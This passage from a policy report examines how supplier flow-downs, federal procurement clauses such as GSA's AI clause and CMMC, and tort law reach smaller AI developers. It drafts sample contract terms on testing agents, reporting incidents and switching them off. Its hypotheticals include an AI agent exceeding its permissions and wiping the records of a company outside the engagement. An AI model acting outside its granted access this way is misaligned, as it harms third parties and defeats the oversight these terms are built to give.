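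Examiners can find a problem at an ordinary supplier more easily than they can make the supplier fix it. The Act gives the agencies full enforcement powers over "bank service companies", which banks own, but lets them only regulate and examine other contractors. On 11 September 2026 the three main banking agencies announced a way to bring enforcement cases against core providers, the few large companies that run small banks' main ledgers and back-office systems. According to Mondaq's *Federal Financial Agencies Shift Third Party Risk Management*, the agencies reason that a core provider takes part in running a bank's affairs, so they can treat it as an "institution affiliated party".

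That label comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and usually applies to a bank's directors and staff. The Act lets an agency decide case by case who else takes part in a bank's affairs, so courts may still accept this reading after *Loper Bright*. Whether a supplier qualifies depends on how much the bank relies on it. Firm C is unlikely to qualify if its agent handles one task, but it might if the agent ran a small bank's accounts.

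### Power to penalise the supplier

In health care, Congress turned a contract duty into a direct mandate. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) power over how insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the clearing houses that process their claims handle patients' information, but no power over the companies they hire. HHS's 2000 privacy rule therefore used a flow-down. A hospital could give patients' records to a supplier, which the rule calls a business associate, only under a contract that limited what the supplier could do with them.

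If a billing company left those records on an open server, HHS could not penalise it, but the hospital could end the contract or sue. HHS could act against the hospital mainly if the hospital knew of a pattern of violations and did nothing. HIPAA Guide's *HHS Confirms When Business Associates Can be Held Directly Liable* explains that business associates had "only a contractual responsibility".

In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors billions of dollars to move to electronic records. This put many more records in the hands of software companies. The Act also made business associates directly liable for complying with much of HIPAA. HHS issued the detailed rule in January 2013, and companies had until that September to comply.

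HHS lists ten failures for which it can now act against a business associate, including misusing patient information, failing to secure electronic records, failing to report a breach to the hospital, and punishing someone for making a complaint. A business associate must also sign an agreement with any subcontractor that handles the records, and take reasonable steps if the subcontractor seriously breaks it.

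The 2013 rule made subcontractors directly liable too, as Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013) explains, so the duty continues down the chain. Under the same rule, a company can be a business associate without having signed an agreement, as Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019) points out. Its status depends on the work it does with patient information, so a supplier cannot avoid the law by refusing to sign.

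Contracts still settle details such as who answers a patient's request for an electronic copy of a record. If the contract gives that job to the supplier and the supplier fails to do it, HHS can act against the supplier. But HHS can hold suppliers only to the duties that Congress listed for them. For example, HIPAA limits what a patient pays for copies, and the HITECH Act did not extend that limit to business associates, so if a supplier overcharges, HHS can act only against the hospital. A drafter who copies this model for AI should list every duty that the agency is to enforce against suppliers.

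HHS has used the power sparingly. Its first settlement with a business associate came in June 2016, nearly three years after the compliance deadline. Catholic Health Care Services in Philadelphia, which provided IT services to nursing homes, paid $650,000 after the theft of an unencrypted phone that held data on 412 residents. JD Supra's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability* records a $100,000 settlement in May 2019. Medical Informatics Engineering, an Indiana maker of medical-records software, paid it after hackers accessed the data of about 3.5 million people. The payments came to about $1,600 per person affected in the Philadelphia case and three cents in the Indiana case. The Indiana company also agreed to pay $900,000 to 16 states, whose attorneys general can enforce HIPAA under the HITECH Act.

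The largest of these early cases came in 2020, when CHSPSC, a company that provides services to hospitals, paid $2.3 million over a breach that affected more than 6 million people. By October 2024 HHS had reached settlements or imposed penalties in 152 HIPAA cases of all kinds, totaling about $145 million. Most were against hospitals, insurers and others that HHS could already pursue before 2009.

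It is hard to tell whether making suppliers directly liable under HIPAA has made medical records safer. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a claims processor that HIPAA covers, exposed the data of about 190 million people. But direct liability lets HHS investigate a careless supplier without going through a hospital, and customers cannot waive the supplier's duty to protect records.

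Firm C is already in this position. It handles patient files, so it is a business associate under HIPAA, and so is its model provider if patient information passes through the provider's API. HHS could fine Firm C for leaking a file, but HIPAA gives HHS no power over an agent that reads the file correctly and recommends the wrong dose. That is a matter for the FDA if the agent is a medical device.

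Nuclear suppliers have had direct duties for longer, under Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Directors and responsible officers of companies that supply safety parts to nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC can fine individuals who knowingly fail to do so. Its rules, 10 CFR Part 21, normally give a supplier 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect, and two days to notify the NRC once an officer learns that a reportable defect exists. Purchase documents for these parts must state that Part 21 applies, but the duty does not depend on the contract.

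Part 21 treats general-purpose products sensibly. A company that makes ordinary valves or chips for any buyer has no duties under it. The duties fall on whoever tests such an item and accepts it for safety use, a process called dedication. An AI statute could work the same way, with Firm C taking on duties when it uses a general model for drug doses or payments. The comparison is weaker on testing, because Firm C cannot examine the inside of its supplier's model as an engineer can with a valve. A drafter should also check Part 21's current wording, since a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months.

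| Regime | Regulator's power over the supplier | Consequence for a supplier that fails | AI firms it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: section 215 and CIP-013 | None | Contract claim by the utility | Firms that sell software for grid control systems |
| Credit unions | None since the end of 2001 | Contract claim, or loss of the customer | Firm C, if it sells to credit unions |
| Banks: Bank Service Company Act | May examine its work and write rules for it | Findings that client banks can read; an enforcement case in limited circumstances | Firm C, and perhaps its model provider |
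| Health care: HIPAA since 2009 | May investigate and fine it | Federal penalties and state lawsuits | Firm C, and its model provider if it receives patient information |
| Nuclear: section 206 and Part 21 | May inspect and fine it | Penalties, including for individual officers | Firms that supply software for plant safety systems |

### The EU and UK rules for financial suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, combines compulsory contract terms with direct oversight. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must include terms in their contracts with technology suppliers that cover matters such as where the supplier keeps data, how it helps during an incident, and when the customer can end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the customer and its regulators inspect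 and audit the supplier. A bank cannot bargain these terms away, and the supplier knows that its other EU financial customers will need them too.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company whose main business is training AI models. The authorities can demand information from these companies and inspect them. If a company refuses, they can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. The authorities can only recommend changes to how a company manages its risks. If it ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it.

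The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, wrote *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) with three other trade groups after a meeting of banks, regulators and suppliers, including Anthropic. Some participants described the EU's DORA rules as overly prescriptive, particularly about subcontractors.

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then apply rules to the services the supplier sells to financial firms, including requirements for incident reports and regular tests. They can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, or restrict its sales to financial firms. The rules were ready in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated anyone a year later,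 when the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance. The committee urged the Treasury to start with major AI and cloud providers.

Firm C is too small to be critical to either financial system, but its model provider might be. It would make sense for the regulator to oversee the provider, on which hundreds of banks and suppliers depend, and for Firm C's customers to oversee Firm C through their contracts.

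### Recent US guidance on AI suppliers

US banking agencies are moving in the opposite direction. Their non-binding joint guidance of 2023 describes in some detail how a bank should vet suppliers and negotiate contracts. On 11 September 2026, they and the NCUA proposed a replacement. According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies believe that examiners and banks had come to treat the 2023 document as a checklist. The proposed text states that there are no generally expected contract terms and creates no presumption that a bank should directly oversee its suppliers' subcontractors, which in Firm C's case would include the model provider.

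A bank would not face supervisory action merely for departing from the new guidance, though the agencies could still act on a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December, and the 2023 guidance stays in effect until they finish the new one (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

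The agencies have left a gap on AI. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on models, the quantitative tools that banks use for jobs such as credit scoring. The new version discusses suppliers' products but sets no enforceable standards, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't help a bank that buys Firm C's agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says these models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

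The banking agencies' older security guidelines under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act still require banks to obligate their suppliers, by contract, to protect customers' information. This requirement does pass down to suppliers, but it concerns data and does not cover what an AI agent does with the bank's money.

Since May 2025, an HHS anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to learn whether their decision-support tools use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not bind the tools' makers, so hospitals have to ask for the information. Neither HHS nor FERC appears to have issued general guidance on safety terms for AI suppliers. The grid standards treat an AI agent like any other software in the control systems they cover.

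### A sample clause for Firm C

The agencies have not written standard terms, so a hospital or bank has to draft its own. The clause below would go into its contract with Firm C. "Customer" is the hospital or bank, "Supplier" is Firm C, and "Model Provider" is the company whose model the agent uses.

> 1. Before the Customer first uses the Agent, and after every Material Change, the Supplier shall test the Agent on tasks representative of the Customer's own and try to make it exceed its permissions. The Supplier shall give the Customer the written results, including every failed test, at least 10 business days before the Agent goes into use.
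> 2. A Material Change is a new version of the underlying model, a new tool or source of data, or any change in what the Agent may do without human approval. The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice of a Material Change. If the Model Provider gives the Supplier less notice, the Supplier shall tell the Customer within one business day, and the Customer may suspend the Agent without charge until it receives new test results.
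> 3. The Supplier shall report to the Customer within 24 hours of learning that the Agent has acted outside its permissions, disclosed confidential records, or contributed to an injury or a wrong payment. The Supplier shall send a full account within 15 days. The Customer may give any report to a public authority, despite any confidentiality term in this contract.
> 4. The Supplier shall obtain the Model Provider's written promise to give advance notice of changes to the model and to report promptly any fault or security breach that could affect the Agent. If the Model Provider refuses, the Supplier shall tell the Customer which promise is missing and what it will do instead.
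> 5. The Customer may switch off the Agent at any time. The Supplier shall maintain a tested procedure for the Customer's staff to continue the work without it.

The customer should negotiate hardest over the second item. Firm C could test its agent thoroughly in March and find in April that the provider has replaced the underlying model. Many providers let customers stay on a dated version for some months, which gives Firm C time to test the next one. A dated version does not help if the provider withdraws the model altogether, as Anthropic did at short notice in June 2026. The fifth item covers that case.

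The last sentence of the third item matters because suppliers often treat fault reports as trade secrets. It lets a hospital tell a regulator what went wrong without risking a lawsuit from Firm C, but a requirement to report would have to come from a statute.

The fourth item is the flow-down to the model provider. Firm C may well be unable to get that promise from its provider, so the clause requires disclosure and a substitute, such as staying on a fixed version or keeping a second provider's model ready. If the clause required the promise and Firm C couldn't get it, Firm C would have to break the contract or turn down the customer.

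### Small buyers and large model providers

Firm C buys from companies with many thousands of customers, so it will probably have to accept their standard terms. Banks have the same problem. The Consumer Bankers Association's report finds that banks cannot credibly threaten to leave the few companies that supply cloud computing and advanced models, because there is often no alternative. They struggle to get test results, performance data and lists of subcontractors, and some banks would face legal obstacles even in asking to read a supplier's contract with its own supplier. Opponents of FERC's 2015 proposal similarly argued that utilities had minimal control over their suppliers.

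A lack of information makes this worse. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer may be unable to find the risks in its own changes if it knows too little about the underlying model. If the provider will not share its test results, Firm C has to promise a hospital that an agent is safe without seeing them.

The trade groups want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that no supplier will provide. They also want a bank's duty to end with its direct suppliers, with the bank reviewing those suppliers' checks on their subcontractors. This is fair to the banks, but it leaves Firm C to deal with the model provider alone. The same report makes a better proposal, that the agencies act directly when a critical supplier refuses to cooperate, since an examiner with power under the Bank Service Company Act does not have to bargain.

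Buyers can also act together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify bank suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The guidance proposed in September encourages banks to share their checks on suppliers and to write standard contracts together. A large provider is more likely to accept one clause sought on behalf of thousands of banks than to negotiate with Firm C, and Firm C would save money by passing one set of tests for all its bank customers. To be much use here, certification would have to cover how agents behave as well as the usual questions about data security and finances.

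A firm rule also gives the buyer more leverage. Bankers told the association that they get information out of reluctant suppliers, including AI companies, by pointing to specific passages in the 2023 guidance. They feared losing this leverage if the agencies made the guidance more general, and the September proposal largely does so. It keeps one passage that a bank could still quote. Under that passage, if a supplier will not provide information that the bank reasonably needs, other sources may not be enough to bring the relationship within the bank's risk appetite. DORA's compulsory terms put an EU bank in a much stronger position, because it can truthfully tell a supplier that the law forbids it to sign a contract without them.

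Small suppliers may struggle simply because they do not know which rules their customers have to follow. The association's report describes new technology firms that cannot answer a bank's questions for this reason. Guidance addressed only to banks will not fix that, but a short official guide for suppliers would be a cheap improvement.

### AI firms without regulated customers

Firm B can mostly avoid requirements passed down from regulated customers, because most of its potential customers have no regulator that tells them how to buy software. If a bank asked Firm B for audits and incident reports, Firm B could refuse and sell to a retail chain instead.

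DORA is one exception. It requires the most important EU financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests, generally every three years. Any outside testers they hire must have a good reputation, proven technical skill, professional indemnity insurance, and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct. Firm B would have to meet these conditions to win the work. The conditions apply only to each engagement, so they would not affect how Firm B vets its other customers or protects its altered weights.

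Firm A sells a general model, and a flow-down would reach it mostly through customers like Firm C. Even if many of those customers had strict regulators, the terms would cover only what the regulators' statutes cover. A banking agency can ask about payments, HHS about patient records and FERC about attacks on the grid. None of them has authority to make Firm A test whether its model would help somebody produce a biological weapon.

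## Conditions attached to government purchasing

Firm B can turn down a bank that asks for audits and incident reports, but it may be less willing to turn down the government. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that federal agencies award more than $760 billion in contracts a year, of which about $3.3 billion paid for AI in 2022. An agency that buys an AI product can write safety terms into the contract, and the firm accepts them by signing. A firm that doesn't sell to the government, directly or through a contractor, doesn't take on these duties.

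### What a federal buyer may demand

Congress gives federal agencies less freedom than private companies, which may put almost any lawful condition into their purchases. Under the statutes that require competition for contracts, an agency may include restrictive conditions only as far as necessary to meet its own needs, or where another law authorises them. Without such a law, a safety term must relate to what the agency is buying. If the Treasury hired Firm B to test its network, it could demand evidence that Firm B's agent stays inside that network. It would struggle to justify requiring Firm B to vet its private clients, since the agent works just as well for the Treasury whoever else uses it.

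A contracting officer, who signs for the agency, can negotiate a term for a single contract. To use the term in every contract, the agency adds a clause to its own acquisition regulations, which supplement the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal buying. It normally has to ask for comments on the clause. Under the statute reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Publication of proposed regulations* (2019), a procurement rule that imposes significant costs on contractors cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment, though the agency can waive the wait in urgent circumstances.

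Presidents can also set conditions for all contractors at once. They usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them issue policies that promote economy and efficiency in procurement (Burrows and Manuel, *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, 2012). For decades courts asked only whether a policy had a close enough link to those two aims. In 1979 an appeals court let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, reasoning that lower prices would save the government money.

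Three appeals courts took a narrower view after President Biden required in 2021 that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024) explains that these courts reasoned that the Act governs how the government buys and does not let a president make the contractors themselves more efficient. Under that reading, an order that every AI contractor publish a safety plan for all its products would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A contract term about the product the agency is buying should be valid under either reading.

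Congress can go further than a president. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. It could similarly bar agencies from buying hacking agents from any firm that doesn't vet all its customers. For now the only statute on AI contracts is a modest one, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which told the White House budget office to make sure that these contracts address matters such as privacy and the security of training data and algorithms.

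States can also set terms for their own purchases, but they cannot use purchasing to punish conduct that federal law already governs. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that banned the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Court treated the ban as regulation because the state was not trying to get a better deal on what it bought.

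### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the civilian government and runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that other agencies order from. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft AI clause as part of a routine update to the Schedule and allowed two weeks for comment, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April.

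GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) used the term "service provider" for any company outside the contract that supplied, ran or licensed the AI, even at one or more removes. The contractor was responsible for the provider's compliance even if the provider was not a subcontractor. If Firm C had sold its agent to a government hospital under these terms, it would have been responsible for the compliance of its model provider, whose only connection with the sale was Firm C's API account. In a similar sale, Firm B would probably have been responsible for the compliance of the company that published its model's weights.

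The contractor had 30 days after winning the contract to disclose every AI system it used. It also had to use only American AI, report security incidents within 72 hours and let the government run automated tests against benchmarks the government did not have to reveal. The contractor had to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse requests on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. The ban on such refusals could have made products less safe. If Firm B's agent stops and asks before it accesses an unfamiliar network, an agency could have called that discretionary policy a breach of contract.

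Tillipman's *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) calls the arrangement a "David and Goliath problem", because the smallest company in the chain becomes responsible for the largest. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, accepts the reason for it, which is that the clause would achieve little if the government dealt only with the visible seller while the real risk lay in the underlying model. But the seller may have no practical way to check what the model provider does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) adds that the definitions would cover AI features inside ordinary accounting or personnel software, and that "any lawful" use could include uses the product was never designed or tested for. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry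 Council, another trade group, thought the American-only rule was unlikely to be technically feasible.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and issued the final clause on 28 September. It made large changes each time.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any AI capability | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
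| Suppliers covered | Anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in four defined roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for models from US-incorporated companies | Preference for US systems, and disclosure of changes made for a foreign government |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI Principles", including neutrality | The same principles, in more detail | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

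The change to supplier coverage addresses a complaint from makers of open models. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, argued that the June draft's flow-down requirement was unworkable for developers of open-weight models (summarised in PSC, 2026). Nvidia told GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The final clause roughly follows that principle. A company that publishes weights and never sees the government's data has no duties under the clause, but a provider that processes the data through an API does.

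The contractor must now make its best efforts to vet such subcontractors and can use their attestations as evidence. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor using another company's model may still be responsible for requirements it can meet only with that company's help. The main deadlines are:

- 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, with daily updates until the contractor resolves it.
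- 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself.
- Seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or its performance.
- 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, or five business days after a provider announces that it is withdrawing one.

The contractor must also give officials a way to oversee the system and intervene. When an agent works in several steps, it must record them and make a summary available. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this requirement covers the recorded steps, not the model's internal reasoning. The government can suspend use at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25% of the order's value.

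These are good terms for protecting data, and the seven-day notice about guardrails would suit a safety statute. But the clause does not require a test for dangerous capabilities, and a contractor would not have to report that its agent had damaged a third party's network unless the incident also threatened government data or broke some other term.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency's buyers depart from its published regulations across a whole category of contracts. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA says formal rulemaking will follow. A contractor could argue that GSA should have finished the rulemaking first. GSA could fairly answer that it published the June draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, about four months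 before the clause took effect. The contractor would reply that GSA then rewrote much of the text without asking for comments on the new version.

### Defence cybersecurity as a precedent

The Pentagon has passed security duties down through contracts for more than a decade. It introduced its first clause on protecting sensitive technical information in November 2013 and widened it in 2015 to cover most sensitive but unclassified defence information. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. They also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and put the clause into subcontracts that involved the same kind of information.

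Nobody checked the controls before awarding a contract. Schoemaker reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic ones. For example, they did not consistently enforce strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Nine companies are a small sample, but all of them had accepted the clause, and a single weak supplier can be enough for an attacker to succeed.

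From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and file their scores. The Pentagon also designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required an outside audit before almost any award. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the burden. According to Schoemaker, the Pentagon's revised plan cut the number of companies needing an audit from about 221,000 to about 78,000. The scheme now has three levels.

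| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The 110 NIST requirements | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the firm itself on less sensitive contracts |
| 3 | The same, on the most critical programmes | The 110, plus 24 more against skilled state attackers | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

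At every level, a senior official must affirm each year that the firm still complies. The Pentagon began putting the requirement into contracts on 10 November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessments. The rule schedules outside certification at Level 2 from 10 November 2026 and Level 3 a year later. It extends the requirement to all applicable contracts from 10 November 2028, 15 years after the first clause.

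A subcontractor's level depends on the information it handles. If the main contract requires outside certification at Level 2, a subcontractor that handles the sensitive information needs outside certification too, however small it is. One that handles only ordinary contract information needs Level 1. Suppliers that sell only off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

Schoemaker puts the scheme's estimated cost outside the Pentagon at $4 billion a year, an average of roughly $18,000 for each of the 221,000 companies. On the Pentagon's figures, Level 2 certification would cost a firm of Firm B's size about $35,000 a year, excluding the controls themselves. For Level 3, the Pentagon estimated that a small firm would spend $2.7 million on new security engineering and $490,000 a year to maintain it, or 18% of Firm B's annual revenue at the start and about 3% a year afterwards. Requiring small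 AI firms to protect their weights against foreign intelligence services could be similarly expensive, because Level 3 addresses that kind of attacker. Schoemaker recommends sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk justifies them.

### False statements of compliance

When a contractor lies about compliance, the government can do more than cancel the contract. The False Claims Act of 1863 applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $28,619 per claim as of 2025. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm cannot avoid liability by choosing not to check whether its claim is true. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a firm can be liable for failing to disclose that it broke a requirement if the omission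 makes its claim misleading, but only if the requirement was material to the government's decision to pay.

An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. This gives whistleblowers at small firms a financial incentive that none of the state frontier laws provides.

In January 2021, for example, the Massachusetts defence contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a whistleblower's suit, and the whistleblower received $851,000. A settlement of that size would equal nearly a third of Firm B's annual revenue.

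The Act punishes companies for misstating their security, so MORSECORP would have had little to fear from it over a score of −142 if it had reported the score promptly, though it might have lost contracts. When a contract's AI clauses are vague, liability under the Act can also fall on the wrong company. Tillipman points out that a whistleblower will sue the seller that holds the contract, even if the failure happened at a model provider that the seller could not inspect. A drafter can reduce that risk by asking the seller to certify only what it can check, such as the results of its own tests.

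### Security terms for AI that the Pentagon buys

Congress extended the defence precedent to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering model weights, training data and source code as well as ordinary computer systems. The framework must address risks such as theft, insider threats and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must base it on existing schemes such as CMMC and then write it into its acquisition rules.

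These duties will depend on a Pentagon contract rather than a compute threshold, so they could cover Firms A and B. Section 1513 is therefore the closest federal law comes to a duty to secure model weights for developers below the frontier. It is still far from a working rule, and the CMMC's history suggests that a contract term without checks would achieve little.

Section 1532 concerns where a model comes from. It requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems, and restricts contractors' use of it in defence work. If Firm B had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, it would have to rebuild its agent on another model before taking defence work.

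### Firm B as a subcontractor

No agency appears to publish the share of AI developers that sell to the government, or the share of below-frontier developers that do. The federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI in 2022, under half of one percent of its contract spending, though the amount has probably grown a great deal since. Without better figures, a legislature should assume that purchasing terms will not reach most of the firms it wants to cover.

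Suppose an IT contractor wins a $2 million order under a GSA contract to test a civilian agency's network, and pays Firm B $300,000 to run its agent. The agent is a material feature of the purchase and reads the agency's files, so the clause applies. Because Firm B operates the agent and handles the data, the contractor must pass the clause's relevant terms down to Firm B.

Firm B runs its own copy of the model, so the developer that published the weights never sees the agency's data, and the clause does not apply to that developer. If Firm B rented its model through an API, the model provider would have to accept the terms, and might refuse. Even when it runs its own copy, Firm B may have to explain where its model came from. Contractors need not pass down the terms on foreign control for fully open models, whose code and training data are published along with their weights, but Will reports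 that models with only open weights are not exempt.

If the agent damages the agency's files, Firm B has to report it quickly enough for the contractor to meet its 72-hour deadline. If the agency then terminates the order for cause, the contractor could owe up to $500,000 for removing the system, and it will want Firm B to share that cost. Firm B should settle this before signing, since $500,000 is more than its whole fee.

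If the agent instead strays into a private company's network, the clause may not require a report. An agency could write Firm B's other duties into the contract, requiring it to report any such incident, test each new version and secure the altered weights. All three terms clearly relate to what the agency is buying.

On a defence contract, the agent might copy sensitive information onto Firm B's computers. Firm B would then need CMMC Level 2, and perhaps outside certification, which would cost about 12% of a $300,000 fee each year. CMMC applies to the systems that hold the information, so Firm B could build a separate, well-defended network for this job and leave its other systems unchanged. Or it could decline the work and lose 2% of its revenue.

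### Purchasing power used for other aims

An administration can change contract terms much faster than Congress can change a statute, and it can use them for purposes other than safety. The neutrality rules in GSA's drafts came from a July 2025 executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. GSA dropped most of these rules but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but said the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

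MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the Pentagon's own contract language on unbiased AI, issued in October 2026. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a notice that its model's output seems to break the unbiased AI principles, and the guidance also covers subcontractors. The Pentagon has thus worked out deadlines, documents and remedies for regulating an AI model's political tone, and a rule on testing or incident reports could use them too.

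In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

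Anthropic had plenty of other customers and the money to fight in two courts. Firm B might instead delete the limit that an official disliked. Tillipman objects more broadly that the parties to a contract can rewrite it without any public process. OpenAI, for example, used social media to announce changes to its Pentagon agreement within days of making it, after a public backlash.

Congress could limit this danger by listing in a statute the safety terms that agencies must use, and by barring agencies from making a supplier weaken a safeguard that the law or the supplier's own safety plan requires. A small firm would also need written reasons and a quick appeal if an agency excluded it.

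## Making smaller developers pay for harm

A firm that sells neither to the government nor to regulated customers can avoid all the contract terms described so far, but it can't avoid tort law. Tort law has no compute or revenue threshold, and an injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act. However, a small firm may cause far more harm than it can pay for.

### Negligence, defective products and broken statutes

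Suppose Firm B's agent leaves its client's network and wipes the records of a company that never hired Firm B. If the company sues for negligence, much of the argument will be about whether Firm B took reasonable care. US judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which skipping a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If a $60,000 safety test would have cut the chance of a $5 million accident by two percentage points, it would have prevented $100,000 in expected harm, so Firm B was careless to skip it.

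The company could still lose. Many US courts reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, and judges disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The company would also have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which may be impossible without Firm B's logs.

Product liability covers defects in a product's design, manufacture, or warnings. In principle, the maker of a defective product owes damages however careful it was. In practice, courts in many states find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so a design case can look much like a negligence case. Product liability mostly covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, so it is also a poor fit for purely financial losses.

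A breach of a statutory duty can make a negligence case easier to win. If a firm breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect, many US courts treat the breach itself as carelessness or as evidence of it, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The state frontier laws place no duties on Firms A, B and C, so victims can't use those laws this way against them. A statute requiring Firm B to test each new version of its agent would also help later victims sue, unless it barred private claims.

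### Whether an AI app is a product

The most influential US ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a small company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the app caused the death.

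The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida's courts follow a legal guide that illustrates "product" with physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example when a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product, because the plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

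The Florida federal court made the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims concerned problems such as the app's failure to check ages, its lack of ways to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

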